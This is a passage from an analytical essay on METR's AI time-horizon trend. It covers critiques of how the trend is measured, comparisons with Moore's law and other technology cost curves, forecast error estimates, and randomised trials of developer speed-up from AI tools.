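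Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that the bend could instead come from the tests changing at the same time as the models. METR's suite combines very short, single-step tasks with much longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step greatly improves the chance of finishing the task. For example, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% raises the chance of completing 100 steps in a row from 37% to 61%. Steady progress would therefore look like a speed-up once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. Lewis finds the bend at a score of about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

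The ECI may have a similar flaw. Benchmarks released since 2024 lean towards mathematics, coding and reasoning, and Lewis calculates that they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If so, the two measures bend at the same time because they share a flaw, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive.

More recent evidence is harder to explain this way. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigation of Anthropic found a roughly twofold rise in the pace of progress (interval 1.3 to 3) starting in October 2025. The arrival of reasoning models and the end of METR's short tasks both came well before then. However, the new figure is based on the ECI, and newer benchmarks could have distorted that scale again.

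### The argument for superexponential growth

If the doubling time is constant, AI takes as long to go from week-long tasks to month-long ones as it took to go from one-minute tasks to four-minute ones. For people, going from a week to a month is surely easier. Someone who can plan a week of programming, keep track of what they have tried, and notice and repair their own mistakes needs few new skills to continue for a month. If the same is true of AI, later doublings will require less progress than earlier ones, and the doubling time will shorten even if progress is steady.

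If a task is a chain of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% it has the same chance of completing 138, and at 99.9% nearly 700. Each halving of the error rate doubles this horizon, so halving the error rate at regular intervals would produce ordinary exponential growth.

Suppose the agent also learns to catch its mistakes. If it catches 80% of them, its horizon is five times longer than if it caught none. At 90% it is ten times longer, and at 100% it is infinite, so each ten-point improvement lengthens the horizon by more than the one before.

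One objection is that superexponential growth has not been the best fit to past data. In its original paper, METR compared hyperbolic and exponential curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Epoch AI's later result favours acceleration, but a one-time increase in the growth rate explains it at least as well.

Month-long tasks may also require skills that week-long ones do not. They more often involve other people, changing goals, and choices whose quality nobody can judge until much later. In METR's November results, models were weakest at this kind of work, which is also harder to train for.

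Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the doubling time will start to shorten. An agent that catches 50% of its mistakes is far from the steep part of the curve, and no published measurement shows where current agents are on it.

### Whether each doubling is an equal advance

All of these curves use human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their simpler model is

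log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

where *t* is the human time, α depends on the AI's ability and β is a steepness that all the AIs share. In METR's version, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it take any smooth shape that never falls, and let the data choose.

The result is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A more elaborate model that also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty has the same flat stretch.

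Both models predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. The improvement came mostly from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and they found that METR's published figures, suitably rescaled, match their own estimates of AI ability almost perfectly. So the middle of METR's chart may record AI ability more accurately than it records time horizons in minutes.

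Projections are uncertain beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly with task length from there. If difficulty levels off again between week-long and month-long tasks, a small improvement in AI could raise the horizon from a week to a month in one release. If it rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall for a year while AI continued to improve.

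Lewis objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nothing guarantees that an extra hour of time horizon, or an extra ECI point, is always the same amount of improvement. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

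Lewis thinks the exponential may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. In METR's suite, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same progress is fairly linear in test scores but exponential in human hours.

The trend in the horizon, measured in hours, is still the right one for projecting how large a job an AI will be able to take on in two years. But it doesn't show that AI becomes "twice as capable" every few months, as is commonly claimed, because capability has no agreed unit.

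### How much depends on METR's choices

The recent steepening depends on estimates for the newest models, which are the most fragile. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range that leading models crossed in 2025. In a March note for METR, Alexander Barry reworked the estimates to see how much they depend on the analysis. Most reasonable alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised their 80% horizons. Both changes were largest for the strongest models.

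The table gives Barry's results for Opus 4.6. The last column shows the doubling time they imply over the year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was one hour. Barry's changes hardly affect the 50% horizons of older models.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6 horizon | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard method | 12 hours | 3.3 months |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 3.8 months |
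| Adjusting for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 4.1 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for noise | 5.3 hours | 5.0 months |

The second row shows that, strangely, the standard method *lowers* a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on short tasks. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and moves the point back to shorter tasks.

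The adjustment for noise addresses another bias. Barry estimates that the time one person takes on a task is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and an expert's guess within a factor of four. With measurements this noisy, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite. Barry is very uncertain about the size of the correction.

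Even the last row gives a doubling time shorter than the long-run figure of 6.4 months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the line, but the acceleration does not seem to come from the analysis alone. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these adjustments.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, is also cautious about individual figures. In METR's January note, he says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he stands by the long-run slope, a doubling every six or seven months. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so he expects even errors that grow with task length to have little effect on the slope. He is less sure about the acceleration in 2025. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer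 tasks could distort the recent slope.

### Whether the tasks resemble programming work

Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) is the harshest criticism of the chart. METR gives its tasks a "messiness" score for features of real work such as changing conditions and costly mistakes. Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. That figure is well out of date, because it comes from the original paper, whose best model had a horizon of under an hour. But even the messier half was fairly tidy. Second Thoughts reports that the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

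Witkin also worries that models have memorised answers. Of the 35 families of longer tasks he could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Barry's results suggest that this has only a small effect on most models. About 15% of the newer suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

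The human times are a more serious problem. METR recruited people largely through its staff's professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with speed bonuses that Witkin considers too uncertain to matter. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors on some issues from METR's own code. A constant error would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Witkin argues that the error is probably not constant, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Correcting for this would compress the scale and lengthen the doubling time.

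This effect can be roughly bounded. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling 7.7 times, or about once every 4.6 months. Suppose an expert would do the 12-hour task 18 times faster, in 40 minutes, but would save no time on the 3.5-minute one. The horizon would then have doubled 3.5 times, or once every ten months. That is less than half the pace on METR's chart, but more than twice the pace of Moore's law.

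Witkin's objections are good reasons to distrust the number of hours and to widen the range of growth rates, but only a bias far worse than any he documents could remove the growth. He goes too far when he says, in an exchange with readers of Transformer, which published the essay, that the chart should not change anyone's mind at all.

It is unclear how far the trend applies beyond the kind of task METR uses. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job does not predict whether a model will succeed, which is puzzling if price reflects the hours of work involved. Kwa says he still can't explain it. He also points out that companies can train models on any task that a computer can mark, so automatically marked benchmarks will tend to overstate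 performance on real work.

In March, METR (2026) measured one such gap, between code that passes tests and code that a project would accept. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects in which automated tests decide whether a repair works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the AI results to that rate.

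After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the problem.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it does not conclude that AI cannot write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

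The evidence on growth is much weaker. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

A stricter standard could still change the time-horizon curve considerably. If maintainers accept three-quarters of the changes that pass the tests, regardless of task length, an agent needs a 67% pass rate to have an even chance of acceptance. Under METR's formula with a β of 1, its horizon is then cut in half. If maintainers accept only 55%, the agent needs a 91% pass rate and its horizon falls to a tenth of the original. If they accept fewer than half, the agent has less than an even chance of acceptance on tasks of any length.

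Conversely, if better code raised the acceptance rate from 55% to 75%, the horizon by the maintainers' standard would grow fivefold without any change in the test results. METR saw some movement in that direction, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The length of task that an agent can complete to a maintainer's satisfaction could therefore grow faster for a while than METR's chart suggests, though from a much lower starting point.

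## How the trend compares with Moore's law and other long exponentials

METR's measurements cover only seven years, too short a period to show how long such a trend can last. The record for chips covers more than sixty years, and researchers have collected cost histories for dozens of other technologies. Forecasters can use these histories to estimate how often exponential trends continue and how far off forecasts tend to be, and to see what happens when one source of growth runs out.

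### How Moore's law began and changed

In 1965 Gordon Moore headed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975.

The line in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) showed the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, not the largest chip that anyone could make. Adding components to a chip spreads its fixed costs more widely but also makes more chips defective, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate size. That size was 50 components in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He was less sure about the longer term, but saw no reason for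 the rate to change much for at least ten years.

The forecast came true. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth into three factors. The last column of the table below converts each factor into doublings.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
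| All three multiplied | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and the lines on them to keep getting finer at the same pace. Cleverness in using the space on a chip had contributed the most, but it was nearly exhausted because the newest memory chips wasted very little space. He expected only one more factor of four from it. Larger chips and finer lines alone give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore himself estimated that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

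Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* instead attributes the change to a shift from memory chips to processors, which are less dense. Moore's paper relies on the limit to cleverness, but the choice of chip does affect the count. In 1975 he expected chips with several million components within ten years, whereas the Computer History Museum puts an Intel processor at nearly five million in 1995. Counting different chips can therefore change the slope of the trend, much as METR's new tasks changed the slope of its own.

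The 1975 slowdown is also a real example of the pattern in Ge and colleagues' theorem about multiplied S-curves. One source of growth ran out, and the total kept growing at about half the rate. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes all of Moore's law as a series of innovations that each followed an S-curve.

Mollick (2006) finds it curious that people call Moore's law a "stable ruler", given its actual performance. Part of its later stability came from planning. Chip companies used the law to schedule their research, and from the 1990s until 2016 they published a shared roadmap of the improvements each part of the industry would need to deliver. Thousands of engineers were told to make the forecast come true, and the Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

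### What stopped while transistor counts kept rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Moore pointed out in 1965 that shrinking a circuit let it run faster for the same power per unit of area. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) notes that this implied a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. The 18-month version of Moore's law, on which Matt Webb's "10 years" depends, therefore describes speed, while the two-year version describes the number of transistors.

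Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep smaller, faster transistors from overheating. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion steps a second in 2004 and about 6 billion in 2023. If clock speed had doubled every two years, it would have reached about 2,800 billion.

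Transistor counts hardly slowed. The 2004 processor had 125 million, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. That is a doubling every 23 months, although the H100 is a different kind of chip and about seven times larger. To benefit from the extra transistors, programmers had to divide the work among several processors running at once, which is difficult for many programs. Hard disks had a similar history. Their storage density doubled roughly every year for decades, but the Computer History Museum's *2015* explains that their speed lagged far behind because a disk has to spin and an arm has to move across it.

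In 2010, someone who bought computers for their speed would have said Moore's law was over, even though transistor counts were still doubling. Similarly, the time horizon for AI programming could keep doubling for years after people stop getting faster at the work they care about.

### The rising cost of each doubling

According to Intel's *Press Kit*, transistor counts double "with minimal rise in cost". That describes the price of a chip, but the cost of designing the next generation rose a great deal. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

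The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers needed to keep up the same pace doubles about every ten years, and Moore's law held because the industry kept hiring more of them.

This measure treats percentage growth as the researchers' output. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. But percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether an exponential can continue, and the industry needed more and more researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

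*The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip plant doubles about every four years. Over ten years, a plant would cost 5.7 times as much and make chips with 32 times as many transistors. The industry could afford the rising cost because its sales also grew.

### AI programming on the same five measures

AI Digest calls METR's trend "a new Moore's Law for AI agents". Kevin Roose made the comparison in an April 2026 New York Times article, which The Indian Express republished as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. He writes that Moore's law held for more than 50 years, but this is true only of the version with a two-year doubling time, since the yearly doubling ended in the 1970s. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the doubling times of several AI measures with Moore's law and finds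 that many are shorter.

| | Moore's law | AI time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people count | Transistors on a chip | Human working time for tasks that an AI completes half the time |
| Doubling time | 1 year until about 1975, then about 2 years | 196 days since 2019, or 131 days since 2023 |
| Length of record | 63 years (1959 to 2022) | 7 years (2019 to 2026) |
| Doublings so far | about 36 | about 13 |
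| Cost of each doubling | About 15% more researchers than for the one before | Roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times as much training compute |

The 36 doublings in transistors per chip run from one in 1959 to 80 billion in the H100. The 13 doublings for AI are the period METR's data covers divided by its long-run doubling time. Moore had a record of about six doublings when he made his forecast in 1965, and 16 by 1975. METR's record is between the two, and the growth rate of chips halved shortly after 1975. This shows that 13 doublings do not establish a permanent rate, though it is no reason to expect AI to slow down at the same point.

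The two figures in the last row are hard to compare. O'Neill and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and the range in the table combines that rate with METR's two doubling times. Compute became cheaper over time, partly because of Moore's law, so spending rose less than compute did. Still, training compute has grown by a large factor with each doubling in METR's trend, while chip-makers spread an 18-fold increase in researchers over more than 40 years.

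The biggest difference is in what people measure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore's law describes a physical quantity, whereas they regard the time horizon as a statistical estimate that researchers can criticise and improve. A better test would not change the number of transistors in a 1975 chip, but METR revised its estimates for existing models when it changed its tasks, and the new estimates still have wide intervals.

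Unlike transistor counts, time horizons also can't be added together. Two agents with one-hour horizons do not make an agent with a two-hour horizon. O'Neill and colleagues overlook this when they project that AI will be 5,000 times "more capable" than GPT-4 by 2030. The 5,000-fold increase they calculate is in the length of tasks.

Hours may also not work as a general unit. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on METR's measure, doubts that time can put tasks that are difficult in unrelated ways, such as digging a canal across Mexico and discovering the laws of electromagnetism, on one scale. It accepts that the measure may track particular skills. Programming probably suits the measure best, since programmers already estimate their work in hours and days.

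The comparison can still be useful. Moore's law tracked the number of transistors on a chip, which could be counted precisely but which most people did not want for its own sake. METR's chart tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete. This is closer to what people want, but it is measured less precisely, so a change in the growth rate is harder to detect.

METR's chart may also be starting to work as a target for companies, as Moore's did. Roose reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve rising. But AI companies can raise a time horizon by training on tasks like METR's, without improving as much at anything else, whereas chip companies could meet their target only by fitting more transistors on a chip.

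### Other technologies and Wright's experience curve

Exponential improvement is common outside computing but usually much slower. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell 39% a year, solar panels about 10%, and beer in Japan 3%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, at about 57% a year.

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed another kind of law in 1936. He related the cost of a product to the total number ever made, now often called an experience curve. The two laws are

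Moore: cost = *B* × e^(−*rt*)

Wright: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *B* is a constant, *t* is time, *r* is the yearly rate of decline, *x* is cumulative production and *w* is how strongly cost responds to it. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. If Wright's law holds, progress depends on effort and experience and will slow if production does, whereas under Moore's law it depends only on time.

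Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each year, they fitted the laws only to earlier data, predicted later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. A more complicated law that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted later costs badly, so they dropped it.

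The two laws did about equally well because production usually also grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with *w* equal to *r*/*g*. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out, and the data closely matched this relationship. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws usually miss in the same direction by a similar amount.

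AI has the same problem, because training compute and the time horizon have both grown exponentially, so the data cannot show whether the horizon depends on time or on effort. If compute stands for all the effort that goes into AI and has doubled every 5.5 months, while the horizon has doubled every 6.4, then *w* (with the sign reversed, because the horizon rises) is 5.5/6.4, or 0.86. If compute growth slowed to one doubling a year, the horizon would double every 14 months under Wright's law and every 6.4 months under Moore's law. People who extend METR's line without considering the inputs are assuming Moore's law.

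Nagy and colleagues also measured how much less accurate forecasts become the further ahead they reach. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

Short-term forecasts of transistor counts have done well. In a test described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, researchers fitted Moore's law to data from 1970 to 2014 and predicted the next four years. Every count fell within the predicted range. Extending a trend can also underestimate progress. The review describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and statistical models predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

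### How large an error to expect for AI

Farmer and Lafond provide a formula for the size of the error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk. It falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. After an unusually good year, the forecast starts from the new level and does not assume a return to the old line. If the shocks are independent, then

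average squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

*K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm, *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and τ is the number of years forecast ahead. The term τ comes from future shocks, which more data cannot reduce. The term τ²/*m* comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) corrects for estimating *K* from the same short record.

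"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its forecasting method on 53 technologies, basing each forecast on only five yearly changes in cost. In more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as fast as the paper's formula predicts.

Applying it to AI requires several assumptions. The first is that the time horizon behaves like the cost of an ordinary technology, except that it rises instead of falling. The record since 2019 gives seven yearly changes, so *m* is 7. A doubling time of 196 days means the natural logarithm of the horizon grows by 1.29 a year.

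*K* is the least certain. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically, with *K* equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. A rate of 1.29 gives a *K* of 1.0, but that rate is well beyond their data, in which even DNA sequencing had a rate of only 0.84.

METR's figures suggest that a *K* of 1.0 is not too high. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a version released that November had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The best model reached an hour in February 2025 and 12 hours in February 2026. If we treat these as three yearly steps, the horizon barely changed in the first, rose 17-fold in the second and rose 12-fold in the third, which gives a *K* of about 1.5. The table also includes a *K* of 0.5 for readers who think the underlying trend is smoother.

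The fraction (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) is not needed here because these values of *K* are assumed rather than estimated from the seven changes. The typical error is a factor of e^(*K*√(τ + τ²/*m*)), in either direction. The last column shows the same calculation for the cost of transistors, with 37 yearly changes and a *K* of 0.24 from Farmer and Lafond's data.

| Years ahead | Predicted growth in time horizon | Typical error if *K* = 0.5 | Typical error if *K* = 1 | Typical error for transistor cost |
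| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 13 times | 2.2 times | 5 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | about 630 times | 4.3 times | 19 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | about 400,000 times | 12 times | about 140 times | 2.4 times |

A two-year forecast of the time horizon is therefore less certain than a ten-year forecast of transistor costs, unless *K* is at the low end. At the long-run rate, a factor of 2.2 is about 7 months of growth, and a factor of five is about 15 months. The slower of the earlier projections for a one-month horizon, March 2028, could easily be wrong by that much.

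A longer record would only partly reduce the error. With 30 years of data and a *K* of 1, the typical ten-year error would fall from 140 to about 40. Even with an unlimited record it would be 24, because future shocks would remain.

These error estimates are probably too low. In real technologies, good years tend to follow good years, and Farmer and Lafond had to allow for this to match the errors they observed. Allowing for it roughly doubles the average squared error, which would raise the two-year figure from five to about ten when *K* is 1. The data since GPT-4 contain only three yearly changes, and if *K* is estimated from those alone, the full formula divides by zero and gives no finite answer.

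Even so, the error after ten years is small compared with the predicted growth, since dividing 400,000 by 140 still leaves growth of almost 3,000 times. But the formula puts no limit on growth, and the unit would probably stop making sense before the horizon reached the predicted length. A 16-hour horizon multiplied by 400,000 is about 3,200 years of one person's work, and few programming jobs of that size are a single indivisible task. I would trust this method for two or three years ahead, but not for ten.

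### Exponentials that ended

A sample of technologies with long exponential records makes persistence look more common than it is, because it leaves out those whose trends ended early. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known which ones to drop. The formula allows for trends that changed later, since such changes occur in the data for the other 53. There was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

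Nuclear power and solar cells came into use at about the same time, but their costs moved in opposite directions. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper, which is about 11 halvings, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. For decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The price of coal has moved up and down for 150 years with no overall trend.

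A trend can last for decades and then reverse. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) records that US coal plants became cheaper to build from 1902 to 1970. Construction costs then rose until 1990 before levelling off.

Aircraft speed is an even closer parallel, because it measures performance. The first official air speed record, set in 1906, was 41 kilometres an hour. In 1976 an American SR-71 jet reached 3,530, which is 6.4 doublings in 70 years. No piloted jet has officially beaten it since. Faster flight was physically possible, but heat, fuel and noise made it too expensive for almost every purpose. Airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003, so passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could in 1976.

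A trend can also end because demand changes. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely, and its price fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the mid-1920s. By then many buyers preferred more comfortable cars from Ford's competitors, and Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927. The equivalent in AI programming would be agents that keep improving at long, well-specified tasks when most of the remaining work is deciding what to build.

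### Software's own slow record

Programmers' productivity did not keep up with an earlier long exponential in computing, the improvement of hardware. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that the price-performance of computer hardware had improved a millionfold in 30 years, which is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. He thought software was progressing at a normal pace and that hardware was the anomaly. He predicted that programming would never see "twofold gains every two years", and he did not expect any single development to bring a tenfold improvement within the next decade.

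He divides the difficulty of programming into two parts. "Accidents" are difficulties that come from the tools, such as slow machines and awkward languages. The "essence" is working out what a program should do and how its many parts should fit together. Better tools remove only accidents, so they can raise productivity tenfold only if accidents take up at least 90% of a programmer's time.

The computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a similar point in the late 1990s about compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. He assumed that all the optimisations in a modern compiler make a typical program run about four times faster, and that researchers had worked on them for 36 years. That works out to one doubling every 18 years, or 4% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year, which would multiply performance by about 22 million over those 36 years.

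Proebsting's law is partly a joke and is based on two round numbers. It also measures how fast programs run, not how quickly people write them. Compilers helped programmers far more by letting them write in easier languages than by making programs faster. But the law is a useful warning against assuming that everything in computing improves as fast as the fastest-improving part.

Brooks's argument applies less directly to AI than to earlier tools. He assumed that a person would always do the essential work, but agents that plan and debug a day-long task are doing some of it. His limit would still hold for any essential work that people still do, and METR's November results suggest that judging what is worth building is the part AI does worst.

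Technical workers' answers to METR's survey imply that AI's multiplier on the value of their work will grow by a factor of 1.9 between 2025 and 2027, just short of the doubling every two years that Brooks said nobody should ever expect. If they are right, AI has brought programming close to the pace of Moore's law for the first time. At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon would grow 13-fold over the same two years.

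## Experiments and surveys on how much faster programmers work

Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon because a researcher has to know how long a person would have taken without AI, and nobody can do the same job fresh twice. The usual solution is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people get the AI. Any consistent difference in time should then come from the AI and not from the choice of work.

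Trials are slow compared with AI progress. METR (2026) points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, before agents could do much unsupervised, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. The main exceptions among the experiments are two trials that METR ran with the tools of early and late 2025. Surveys have tended to report larger gains than experiments, but they also cover better tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration.

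### The 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down

From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers as they completed 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. The tasks took two hours on average. Developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%.

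Predictions before the study were for gains of 24% to 40%, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, an interview with one of the researchers. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast as without it. The measured factor was 0.84, so their estimate was about 1.5 times too high. They had never done the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to check their impression against.

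Willison suspects that people need much longer to learn these tools than most expect, and notes that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. The tasks were also hard for the models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when the trial began, had a time horizon of about an hour. With a β of 1, METR's formula gives it a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task. If a newcomer to the code would have needed ten times as long as these developers, the chance falls to about 5%. Developers could still give the AI smaller pieces of a task, but checking and repairing its work may well have taken more time than it saved.

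The result was already becoming outdated when METR published it in July 2025. One participant, who works on the code of the website LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had become strikingly more capable since February and needed far less guidance. The slowdown therefore can't be used to estimate how the tools of late 2026 affect programmers' speed. The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed remains more relevant, because most current estimates of uplift still rely on people's impressions.

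### The follow-up, and developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

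The table gives the results of both trials, first as a change in time and then as a speed factor. A factor above 1 means developers were faster with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
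| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals in the later trial include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR still thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of conversations with participants and partly because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that benefit most.

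METR (2026) reports that by late 2025, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part in its study. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

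Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each, so the list takes seven hours instead of ten, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the measured saving falls to 19%, and if the developer withholds all four, it falls to zero.

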